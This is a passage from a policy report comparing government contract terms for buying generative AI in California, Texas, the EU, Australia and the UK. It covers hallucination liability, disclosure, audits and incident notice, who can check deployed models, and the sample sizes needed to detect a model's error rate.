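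The amendment requires Carahsoft to report new AI on a state form, the STD 1000. California abolished that form two months later. Unless the two sides have amended the addendum again, it still requires the form.

Terms can also be lost when a master agreement expires. Under NASPO's standard wording, an addendum generally ends with its master agreement, so states that negotiated AI terms under Utah's contracts have to carry them into the next agreement. Iowa also has terms to carry over, because its March 2024 Carahsoft addendum modified the master agreement with provisions on AI usage, according to Starbridge, a database of public contracts.

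### A central contract in Texas

In some states, a central office negotiates contracts for both state agencies and local bodies. The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) has a contract specifically for AI products and services. It resulted from a solicitation posted on July 29, 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT was released.

The Texas contract ranks its documents differently from NASPO's. The template for the service agreement comes fifth, after DIR's contract, its standard terms, a subcontracting plan, and a price index. If a city negotiates a maximum error rate for its chatbot in that agreement, the limit holds only when nothing in DIR's documents contradicts it. This ranking stops a vendor from using the service agreement to weaken the state's terms, but it also makes AI terms safest when DIR writes them, and a gap in DIR's text affects every buyer who doesn't notice it.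 Whether DIR has since added terms on generative AI is unconfirmed.

### California's move from a form to standard terms

California has gone furthest in writing generative AI into its ordinary contracts. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the work in September 2023, and in March 2024 the State of California (2024) published guidelines on buying and using the technology. In the summer 2024 version of its STD 1000 form, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), the California Department of General Services asked bidders whether they or their subcontractors would use or offer generative AI and, if so, to give details.

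The California Department of General Services, the state's central buyer, replaced the form in February 2025. According to its summary, *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), the change shifted the duty of notification to the vendor. A vendor must now give written notice if it intends to supply generative AI, or to use it for work in a way that "materially impacts" a system's functionality, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. A vendor therefore doesn't have to report that an employee edited an email with a chatbot. But the vendor is also the first to decide what is material, and GSA's notice of worse behavior has the same weakness.

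The California Department of General Services' *Updated General Provisions to Incorporate GenAI Contract Terms* (2025) made the new terms compulsory from February 20, 2025. Every solicitation must include the disclosure request word for word, and every new contract gets a set of general AI terms. A further set, the GenAI Special Provisions, applies only when a risk assessment and a consultation with the California Department of Technology indicate moderate or high risk. That department's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) made the assessment, a standard state form, part of the buying process.

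An agency therefore decides before using the product how much protection it needs. If it rates a claims chatbot as low risk because the chatbot's summaries only save reading time, and staff later start approving claims based on them, the contract will lack the Special Provisions unless somebody reopens it. Virginia has a similar sequence. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from the state's data governance office (ODGA) has agencies examine a vendor's transparency, bias testing, security and training data during the purchase. Agencies use the findings to draft contract requirements, but the assessment itself does not bind the vendor.

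California's contracting manual, the California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025), requires an agency that amends an information technology contract written before 2025 to add only the AI definitions and the disclosure duty. The agency may leave out the terms on the quality of the model's output.

### Liability for hallucinations, and a gap on accuracy

Those output terms are unusually strict. The California Department of General Services' *IT General Provisions Cloud* (2025), the standard contract for cloud services, requires generative AI to be equitable, non-discriminatory and reasonably well designed to avoid harm. It also makes the contractor "liable for any Hallucination" that adversely affects the output or the work delivered. It defines a hallucination as "nonsensical, false, or misleading" output that the model produced from bias or its own extrapolation instead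 of real data.

Suppose a chatbot invents a diagnosis while summarizing a claim, and the agency pays a benefit it should have refused. Under GSA's clause, the agency would have to show that the vendor had not made reasonable efforts toward accuracy. In California, it would have to show only that the diagnosis was false, made up by the model, and harmful. The vendor's best defenses would be that the error came from a doctor's mistake in the file, which would make the output wrong but not a hallucination, or that the staff should have checked the output. The vendor would presumably also invoke the contract's general limit on liability.

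The same contract sets a numerical standard for availability but not for accuracy. Cloud services must be available 99.9 percent of the time, averaged over each month, and the state can terminate for default if a service misses that mark in three months out of twelve. A chatbot that was always online but wrong in a tenth of its answers would meet the only numerical standard that applies to it.

The rules on notice of changes have a similar gap. A vendor must report AI that it intends to provide and give advance notice of upgrades that affect availability. But the text does not clearly require notice when a vendor replaces one version of a disclosed model with another that gives worse answers. The contracting manual instructs the state's contract managers to watch for "modifications of previously reported GenAI", but this places no duty on the vendor.

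The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) require a vendor to track the accuracy, relevance and bias of its training data and outputs "over time". The vendor must share its methods, results and underlying data when the state asks, and the state can audit the training data or outputs at any time on reasonable notice. An agency that used these rights every quarter would have a good chance of catching a bad update. But the vendor chooses the "suitable metrics", and the provisions don't set a failing score.

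None of these documents specifically requires a vendor to report AI incidents. A vendor must report a security incident immediately and a data breach within 48 hours. If it discovers that its model has misread dates in claim files for a month, neither deadline applies, because nobody has stolen or exposed any data.

Vendors had a say in the wording. Industry Insider, a trade publication, reported that the state held a forum on its draft terms in December 2024 and took written comments. An earlier version of the cloud section, the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, would have let the state add the Special Provisions on its own authority. In the final text the two parties amend the contract together, still at no extra cost to the state. The state keeps some leverage because it can order a vendor to stop supplying unreported AI until the vendor agrees to the amendment.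 Other changes made the terms stricter for vendors. Failure to disclose, previously a breach, became a "material breach", and ignoring an order to stop now counts as one too.

### Vendors that would not sign

The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* bars agencies from changing these terms without the state's approval. This keeps a hurried official from negotiating them away, but vendors can still refuse to sign.

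In August 2025 the California Department of General Services changed its rules for software that vendors run on their own servers and sell to everyone in the same form, which includes most commercial chatbots. Its *Cloud Computing Software as a Service Procurement Policy and Procedures* (2025) let agencies buy such products with a simple purchase order. At a meeting with state buyers the following February, the department explained that it had been hard to get vendors to sign the state's general and cloud terms, according to its *PART Meeting Recap* (2026).

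The AI terms should still apply, because the contracting manual requires them in every form of contract and counts purchase orders as contracts. But a vendor that refused to sign the cloud provisions is probably still unwilling to be liable for hallucinations. If it accepts a purchase order while its own terms of service require users to check every answer, the state may have to argue about which document governs.

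The California Department of General Services was also planning to accept vendors' own click-through terms for cheap, low-risk digital publications, according to its *PART Meeting Recap* (2025). This is sensible for journal subscriptions, but the risk is that publishers will add chatbots to them, as many software companies have done with their products.

A large enough buyer can get a signed agreement. California State University's contract with OpenAI (2026) supersedes click-through terms. It also lets OpenAI calculate the usage that determines any usage-based fees. In early 2025 the standard terms for universities did not yet include the state's AI language, although the Department of General Services said it would add that language soon.

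### The 2026 order on vendor certifications

On March 30, 2026, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). It gave state officials 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards. These would include safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models that display harmful bias, and civil rights violations such as unlawful surveillance. Officials also had to recommend ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

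Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called the order "legally modest" because it asks for recommendations about certifications that the state "may" adopt. *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), from Akin, another law firm, added that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts. The California Department of General Services' *PART Recap* (2026) reported that the department was still developing the policy in May. It is unconfirmed whether any contract included a certification by December.

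A certification could still help an agency because it is easier to prove that a vendor falsely described its own safeguards than to prove that a model is biased. The same is true of a federal vendor's system card.

In response to Washington, the order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that agencies can easily keep buying from the company. Newsom signed the order four days after a federal court in California temporarily blocked the ban on Anthropic. Anthropic's designation came before the order, so whether it counts as "new" is arguable. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on AI Procurement* noted that a designated company could in theory keep seeking state contracts, subject to legal challenge.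 The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic did not forbid states to buy Claude, so the review would mainly stop state agencies from dropping a vendor out of caution.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI, but apparently not state purchasing. State of AI, a website on AI policy, reports that the White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026, expressly leaves "state government procurement and use of AI" to the states. A state that sets conditions on its own purchases is acting as a customer, and the federal government defends its Unbiased AI Principles on the same grounds.

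Federal pressure can indirectly affect state contract terms. Under OMB's December 2025 memo, a federal agency can ask a vendor what it changed in a model to satisfy another government. A developer that adjusted its model to meet California's ban on discriminatory output might have to disclose the change to a federal buyer looking for ideological slant. Since most developers sell the same model to everybody, they have reason to resist any state term that would be awkward to explain to federal buyers.

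### The GovAI Coalition's templates

A small city cannot write its own AI terms the way California can. The City of San José founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 so that local governments could share the work, and by August 2025 it had more than 850 public agencies. Agencies can copy and edit all of the coalition's templates, which include an AI policy, an incident response plan, a Vendor Agreement and an AI FactSheet. The coalition also runs an online hub of contracts that other governments can use, including a GovAI Coalition listing for a Texas DIR contract.

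The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement is meant to become part of a contract. Its FactSheet is a disclosure form with 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance, bias and the conditions in which a system works badly. A company that joins the coalition's vendor registry pledges to complete a FactSheet for each AI system it intends to sell to governments and to keep it up to date.

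In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 vendor-completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Vendors explained well what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks on that. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Some vendors gave only an overall figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. No vendor used a public dataset that an agency could have used to test a competing product.

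The vendors had understandable reasons for giving incomplete answers. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and state public records laws can expose the rest, so competitors may see a frank answer. Many vendors also build on a model such as GPT-4 and don't know what its developer trained it on. Others used the form as advertising, and one answered the question about performance by stating how much time its product saved on writing reports.

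The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete, not that it is accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues advised against basing a quality certification on the forms alone and suggested using them to start a conversation. One agency official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. The study may understate what agencies learn, because it covered only forms that vendors submitted to the coalition, and vendors may say more in private meetings.

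There is much less evidence about the Vendor Agreement. Hundreds of vendors have used the FactSheet, but no count of signed agreements has been found. A vendor can complete a FactSheet in an afternoon without promising anything, but signing the agreement can cost it money. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers that lists the agreement among its models, warns that unrealistic demands on transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. California's trouble with its cloud provisions suggests that the warning is justified, and a city of 50,000 people has much less to offer a vendor than California does.

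### The texts compared

The table sets California's terms beside the FactSheet. The column for the Carahsoft addendum covers only its 2024 AI amendment.

| | California's standard cloud terms | California's Special Provisions | Carahsoft addendum | GovAI FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | State may scan for security flaws and request the vendor's independent test results | Vendor measures accuracy, relevance and bias over time | None | Asks for measures and results |
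| Change notice | Immediate, for AI the vendor intends to add | Nothing further | Written notice of new or unreported AI | Vendors on the registry pledge to keep it current |
| Incident notice | Security incidents immediately; data breaches within 48 hours | Nothing further | None | None; the coalition has a separate response plan for agencies |
| Audit | Access to systems and records on written request | Audit of training data and outputs on reasonable notice | None | None; reviewers check mainly for completeness |
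| Remedies | Order to stop using unreported AI; termination; liability for hallucinations | Those of the main contract | Order to stop; immediate termination; right to add the Special Provisions | None, unless a contract includes the answers |

California's terms are strongest on AI that a vendor has concealed. They are weaker on disclosed AI that has stopped working properly, where GSA's seven-day notice is better. California has the stronger right to data, since GSA's clause lets the government run its own tests but does not entitle it to the training data. A local agency could improve on both by attaching the vendor's FactSheet to the contract as warranties. A false answer would then breach the contract, although vendors would probably answer fewer questions.

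### No known enforcement

No public case has surfaced in which a government used California's AI terms, the Carahsoft amendment or the GovAI Vendor Agreement to stop a product, end a contract or recover money for a hallucination. California's terms are less than two years old, and officials may have settled problems informally. The state's AI purchases are easy to find because agencies must begin the description of each one in the state's contract registry with the word "GenAI".

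Michigan's experience shows the harm that weak contract terms can do. In 2013 the state hired a company to build an unemployment insurance system with automated fraud detection, and over the next two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The Federation of American Scientists found that the scandal drew little attention to how the state had negotiated the contract. No one looked closely at whether Michigan bought more carefully when it signed a larger contract for the replacement, worth about $78 million over ten years.

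## Model clauses in the European Union, Australia and the United Kingdom

Public buyers in the European Union and Australia can copy AI terms drafted by central officials, much as American cities copy the GovAI Coalition's templates. The terms become binding only when a buyer puts them into a contract and a supplier signs it. The UK has a shared contract for AI, but each buyer writes its own specification of what the product must do.

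### The EU's duties and its blank annexes

The EU's model clauses are based on terms that the City of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems, according to *Draft EU Clauses* (Naves, 2023). A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published a first version in September 2023 and an update on March 5, 2025 (Inside Privacy, *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*). The update has a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other systems.

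The full version is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a schedule that a buyer attaches to its main contract. Before delivery, the supplier must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a benefits chatbot, such misuse would include staff refusing a claim without opening the file. The supplier must reduce these risks and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment. But the supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

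The supplier must hand over technical documentation that lets the buyer or an outsider assess compliance. This includes test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The system must also log events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs it controls and delivers them when the contract ends. Live access to the logs is optional, but a buyer without it can still demand any information needed to demonstrate compliance.

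To allow human oversight, the supplier must build the system so that staff can understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it safely. The system must also enable staff to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers too readily.

The clauses are much less specific about accuracy. They require the system to achieve an "appropriate" level and leave the figures to Annex G, which contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells called the article on accuracy "an empty shell" and found the official commentary on it equally limited. No single figure would suit every system, because an error rate that is harmless in a museum guide could be intolerable in a benefits office, but the Commission could have shown buyers how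 to choose a figure.

A benefits agency might use Annex G to require a test in which the system summarizes 500 old claim files. Two caseworkers would check each summary, and no more than 10 summaries could contain a material error. The clauses would require the supplier to "ensure" that the system meets this standard from delivery until the end of the contract. If 30 summaries contained material errors after an update, the agency could prove a breach. If the agency left Annex G blank, the two sides would have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

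### Audits, and a poor fit with resold models

The buyer can audit the supplier once per calendar year, and also after any "substantial modification". It can use an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. A supplier that fails to fix the defects by the deadline in the audit report is automatically in default. The buyer pays for the auditor and, unless the audit finds a failure to comply, for the supplier's reasonable costs.

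The weak point is the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes that the supplier planned for in its initial conformity assessment. The supplier carries out that assessment itself. If it listed routine model upgrades among the planned changes, it could argue that a new version requires neither a new assessment nor an extra audit, even if the new version gives worse answers.

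The clauses also fit commercial language models poorly. They do not require the supplier to pass the terms on to its subcontractors, and their rules on data assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets used to develop the system. A reseller usually has no access to the developer's training data and cannot let auditors into the developer's offices. A city that commissions its own fraud detector could use the full version almost as written, but a city buying a chatbot through a reseller would have to rewrite much of it.

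### Full version or light

The European Commission's *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025), the Swedish edition of the light version of its model clauses, keeps the full version's duties on risk management, testing, documentation, logging, oversight and correction. It drops the audit, the conformity assessment and the requirement for a quality management system. However, it makes two duties standard that are optional in the full version: helping the buyer assess the effects on fundamental rights, and helping it explain decisions to the people affected.

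While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Sanchez-Graells warned that suppliers might classify their own products as lower-risk to get the lighter terms. He expected most purchases to fall under those terms. A vendor could plausibly claim that a benefits chatbot qualifies for them because it only saves staff some reading.

The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to meet most of the duties in the full version of the clauses, whatever their contracts contain. For systems that help decide who receives public benefits, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, after technical standards ran late. Until then, buyers of these systems generally have to secure the duties by contract. However, the Act's transparency rules, which entitle people to know that they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since August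 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Both versions are voluntary. The Commission describes them as working documents that do not reflect its official position, and leaves full responsibility with the buyers who use them. In *Beyond the Buzzwords*, a guide from the European Institute of Public Administration, O'Connell thought the clauses were at an early stage and expected procurement officers to do much of the work of making them concrete. No count of contracts that include the clauses has been found, nor any study of whether suppliers accept them or behave differently afterward. Sanchez-Graells's criticism is based on the text of the clauses, so it is not evidence on these points.

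### Australia's approvals and circuit breaker

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on technology, published version 2.0 of its AI model clauses on March 17, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. The clauses cover both AI that suppliers use in their own services and AI that agencies commission. They are not mandatory, but in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) expected other customers to adopt at least parts of them.

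The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) also offers a complete contract for AI that runs in the cloud, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, which is "guidance only". The template has one set of AI terms for off-the-shelf products and another for products that the seller configures or builds for the buying agency. The rest of this account covers the off-the-shelf set unless it mentions the other.

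The seller may build its product only on a model that the specification names or that the agency has approved in writing. It must also ask the agency before making a change that would break the agreed requirements, including those on the model's country of origin, its ownership and where the data is held. The agency has more control if the specification names an exact version of the model, because the seller then needs approval for the next version, and the agency can refuse and end the contract. If the specification names only a product family, the seller can probably install a new version from the same company without asking.

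The seller must keep products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and Kaspersky, a Russian security company, out of the agency's systems and the supply chain for the service. Agencies can add other names to the ban. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a law firm's commentary on the equivalent model clause, pointed out that suppliers will have to consider how to prove compliance, because they may not currently monitor their supply chains in an auditable way.

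The seller must test and monitor the system in line with the government's AI Technical Standard and "best industry practice", looking for outputs that could discriminate or cause harm. The agency may also run its own tests. An optional term makes acceptance of the product depend on a trial, and the DTA mentions a 45-day default under one of its purchasing panels. The system must log its decisions and outputs, and the agency can see the logs at any time during the contract. This is better than the EU's default, under which live access is an optional extra.

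The seller must notify the agency immediately if it knows or suspects that an "AI incident" has occurred or that an "AI hazard" exists. GSA's clause allows seven days to report a change that makes a model worse. The trigger that most clearly covers wrong answers, a system "producing incorrect or harmful AI Outputs", is optional. An agency that deletes it may later have to argue that a bad summary was an incident.

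The template also requires a circuit breaker, a control that lets the agency halt the system immediately. A seller that learns of an incident or hazard must itself stop the system. In the set for configured and custom-built products, this duty is optional, and the seller must consult the agency first if stopping would cause worse, irreversible harm. The off-the-shelf set has no such exception, so read literally, it would require a seller to shut down a benefits chatbot over one hazard, even on the busiest day of the month.

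Other duties are nearly absolute. The seller must ensure that the system "does not cause harm to any person", which no developer of a language model can safely promise. One optional term requires that the system not "undermine public confidence in the government". A chatbot might breach that term by accurately describing a failed benefits program, so the term carries the same risk of political misuse that civil liberties groups saw in GSA's drafts.

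Several off-the-shelf terms also mistakenly refer to clause numbers in the other set, which the DTA tells buyers to delete if they don't need it. One of these terms is the exception that protects a seller when the agency helped cause the harm. A court would probably work out what the drafters meant, but an agency should correct the numbers before signing.

The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* says that agencies can use the model clauses with contracts from the government's Digital Marketplace or adapt them for other agreements. As in Europe, no published figures on their use or evaluations of their effects have been found.

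### What binds suppliers in the United Kingdom

The UK's central buyer, the Government Commercial Agency (called the Crown Commercial Service until April 2026), runs a dynamic purchasing system for AI. This is a list of approved suppliers that new companies can join at any time. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page lists chatbots among the products and gives an expiry date of February 23, 2029.

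A public body filters the list by what it needs and invites every matching supplier to compete for a contract of up to four years. Leaving out an eligible supplier could breach procurement rules. The filtered list is valid for only two working days because new suppliers may join. This is a good time for the body to set AI terms, because every bidder sees the specification while still competing for the contract.

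The agency briefed suppliers on the system in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The system's core terms and the schedules included in an order bind suppliers. The published schedules cover subjects such as testing, service levels, security and plans for correcting failures. None is devoted to model accuracy, new model versions or AI incidents, so a buyer that wants a limit on wrong answers should write it into the specification.

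The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* are only advice for buyers in central government departments, though other public bodies may follow them. The Government Commercial Agency says its purchasing system complies with the guidelines, but a supplier is bound by them only if the buyer writes the advice into the contract. The system's documents also include a "letter of understanding" on data ethics. Whether such a letter is enforceable depends on its wording and on whether the contract incorporates it.

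Public bodies can choose whether to use the purchasing system. A notice from the Crown Commercial Service (2023) valued it at £400 million, but that figure does not measure actual spending. No public evaluation of its AI terms has been found.

### One benefits chatbot under each text

Suppose a benefits agency in each place buys an off-the-shelf chatbot that summarizes claim files. In March the supplier installs a new version of the model, which starts leaving specialists' letters out of its summaries. Staff wrongly refuse 40 claims before a caseworker notices in April. In the table, each agency used the standard text with no optional additions.

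| | EU full version | EU light version | Australian template | UK purchasing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Risk assessment, tests against set thresholds, documentation, supplier's conformity assessment | The same, without the conformity assessment | Approved model, no banned systems, testing to the government's standard, circuit breaker | What the order and its testing schedule require |
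| Limit on wrong summaries | Buyer fills in Annex G | Buyer fills in Annex G | Buyer writes it into the specification | Buyer writes it into the specification |
| Notice of the error | Supplier informs the agency when correcting a breach; no fixed deadline | The same | Immediately, if the error is an AI incident or hazard | What the order requires |
| Repair | Immediate correction | Immediate correction | Supplier stops the system after an incident; repair plan within five days of a request | What the order requires; a schedule on rectification plans exists |
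| Inspection | Yearly audit, and another after a substantial modification | Supplier provides proof of compliance on request | Agency can see the logs at any time | What the order requires |

The Australian agency would probably get the fastest response. It could itself halt the chatbot as soon as the caseworker reported the problem, then demand a plan identifying the root cause. It might still lack a working product, because the duty to return to an earlier version on request appears only as an option in the other set of terms.

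An EU agency with a completed Annex G would have the clearest proof of breach, because it could rerun its 500 files and count the bad summaries. Its complaint would also trigger the supplier's duty to correct, which applies whenever the supplier has reason to think the system falls short, even if the agency noticed first.

The EU clauses make the supplier cover other people's claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights. These would not ordinarily include compensation for the 40 claimants whose benefits were wrongly refused, so the agency would have to rely on the liability terms in its main contract. The supplier would argue that a caseworker should have read the file.

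## Who checks a model after it is deployed

In the example of the updated benefits chatbot, staff wrongly refused 40 claims before a caseworker noticed that summaries were leaving out specialists' letters. None of the contracts could help until someone found the fault. Finding and fixing such a fault requires access to the system in use, the expertise to recognize a bad result, a duty to act on it, and the power to make the vendor fix it. In US federal purchasing, at least ten kinds of people and organizations have some of these, but for most deployed models nobody has all four.

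### Ten possible checkers

The table covers a language model that an agency orders under a GSA contract containing the AI clause.

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Duty to act | Power over the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training records; the agency's requests only if it hosts the model | High on the model, low on the agency's work | Notice duties, if it handles government data | Can repair its own product |
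| Prime contractor | Subcontractors' documents and attestations | Often low, if a reseller | Must vet subcontractors and report worse behavior and material violations | Its rights under the subcontract |
| Agency users | Every answer they receive | High on the work, usually low on AI | To do their own work properly | None |
| Contracting officer | The contract, notices and any results the agency obtains | Contracts | Must administer the contract | Can demand correction or terminate |
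| Agency AI office | The agency's own system | Varies widely | Oversees monitoring of high-impact AI | Can press the agency to stop using the model |
| GSA | Models on USAi, and a right to test under the clause | Fairly high | No stated duty to retest everything it sells | Can remove a model from USAi or end a GSA contract |
| CAISI | By agreement with developers and agencies | High | None under the contract | None |
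| Inspector general | Agency records; can subpoena a company's documents | Audits and investigations | Investigates waste and fraud, but chooses most cases | Can recommend action or refer a case to prosecutors |
| GAO | Agency records and many contract records | Audits, with technical staff | Answers requests from Congress | Can only recommend |
| Outside researchers | Usually the public version of the model | Often high | None | None, apart from publicity |

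The developer is technically best equipped to check the model, but it is judging its own product and has no reason to penalize itself. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may never see any bad summaries the model writes.

Within an agency, different people are able to notice a fault, measure it and demand a correction. Suppose one summary in 50 omits a letter from the case file. A caseworker who reads 30 summaries a week would see a faulty one roughly every two weeks and could easily dismiss it as a fluke. The AI office could measure the error rate, but only if someone told it about the problem. The contracting officer could demand a correction but might not know whether the AI office's figures were good enough to support the demand. OMB requires agencies to give employees a way to report outputs that violate the Unbiased AI Principles, but a caseworker may not think of a missing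 letter as a failure of truth or neutrality.

GSA is the government body that comes closest to having everything it needs to check deployed models, at least those on USAi. It runs the platform, employs testers and can remove a model. But the AI clause lets GSA test models without requiring it to, so GSA can put a model on sale and never test it again without breaking any commitment.

CAISI could supply much of the missing expertise, and NIST promised in March that its agreement with GSA would produce tools for measuring performance after deployment. The center's position has since become less secure. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to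 the White House* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Agencies can still use the center's private advice, but outsiders cannot check unpublished work. Close ties to the White House would also make the center a less convincing judge in a case like Anthropic's, where the president had already taken a side.

Other federal testing work has limits too. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should make it harder for developers to train for the test, but a benefits office can't learn from general grades whether a chatbot reads its claim files properly. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released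 the text by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so a contracting officer could hardly cite it in an order.

Inspectors general and GAO have strong powers to obtain records, but their findings usually come late. GAO's AI audit took 18 months, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. Outside researchers can work much faster, but they normally test the public product, and the agency's version may have a different system prompt, different filters and access to different documents. OMB's purchasing memo protects only an agency's right to share test results "internally", so researchers may not be able to compare their findings with the agency's.

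### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 audit shows these gaps in practice. Its auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions, four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. The products ranged from a building maintenance chatbot to software that identifies possible military targets.

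GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the results do not describe federal AI buying as a whole. Every contract in the sample also predates OMB's April 2025 memo and GSA's AI clause. The audit is therefore good evidence of the problems officials had before those documents, but it cannot show whether the new terms work.

Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, told GAO that they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, the staff of Automated Decision Support, a system that helps assess benefit claims, struggled to write criteria for comparing vendors' offers because they lacked technical expertise. They also found the department's standard AI contract language outdated and had to write stronger security terms themselves. Officials at the federal cybersecurity agency relied on specialists to oversee the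 vendor of a system for spotting unusual network activity, but they had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts and reported delays as a result.

All five agencies had difficulty testing AI systems, both before and after awarding contracts. Officials said this was because the systems are varied and complex and need continued testing. For USAi, GSA responded by running performance tests on leading models and tracking the results over time. Its officials told GAO that they needed this partly to judge whether new versions justified their "often much higher prices". Tests for that purpose will mostly measure improvement, so they could fail to show that a new version that writes better summaries also discloses more private information.

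Staff on some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample thought the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, an agency that tests only the model may miss the main cause of its problems. Maven, the military imagery program, gave several vendors relatively small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones.

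FEMA bought its disaster planning tool through an existing Schedule contract, so it could not require testing after the award. Staff could still have read and judged the tool's draft plans, but they could not make the vendor measure the tool's errors. More experts at FEMA would have helped only partly, because the contract still would not have required the vendor to do this.

Agencies also failed to write down what they learned. FEMA used another AI system to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Its officials found that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwellings, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor ways to improve the model but did not document this advice. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. By February 2026, the agency had retired the system.

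Veterans Affairs had a similar lapse with SoKat, software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. The department dropped it in January 2023, before full deployment, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Officials kept no record of what they learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

None of the four agencies systematically collected such lessons, because their policies did not require it. Under a shared contract, if Veterans Affairs finds that a model misreads medical abbreviations, another agency can order the same model without learning of the problem. GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons and submit them to GSA's online library. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. Whether it met that date is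 unconfirmed.

### What a sample of answers can prove

Suppose the benefits agency picks 300 claim files at random from its current caseload. The chatbot summarizes them, and caseworkers find no material errors. The chatbot may still make such errors on other files. If it made them on 1 percent of files, the chance of 300 summaries without one would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9 percent. With a higher failure rate, the chance would be even lower. The agency can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

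Under the statistical "rule of three", the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3 divided by *n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 300 trials, that is 1 percent, which may still be too high for a large program. If the chatbot summarizes 100,000 files a year, up to about 1,000 summaries could be bad. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

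The calculation assumes that the files represent the agency's real work, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the caseworkers catch every error. It also assumes that the model and its settings do not change. A good overall result can hide a problem with a small group. If 5 percent of the files are in Spanish, the sample will contain about 15 of them. If all 15 summaries are good, the agency can conclude only that the failure rate for Spanish files is probably below 18 percent.

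Showing that a new version is worse takes far more work, unless it is much worse. Suppose the old version fails on 1 percent of files and the new one on 2 percent. The agency wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level), and an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase if it is real (the power). With a separate random sample for each version, the usual formula gives the number of prompts per version:

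*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.015 × 0.985) + 0.84 × √(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)]² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The figure 0.015 is the average of the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level in a two-sided test, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The agency has to check about 4,600 summaries in all. At ten minutes each, that takes roughly 770 hours.

A smaller sample would leave too much to chance. With 300 files per version, the agency would expect about three failures from the old model and six from the new one. But two identical models, each with a 1 percent failure rate, would differ by three or more failures about 30 percent of the time, so a vendor could reasonably attribute the agency's result to chance.

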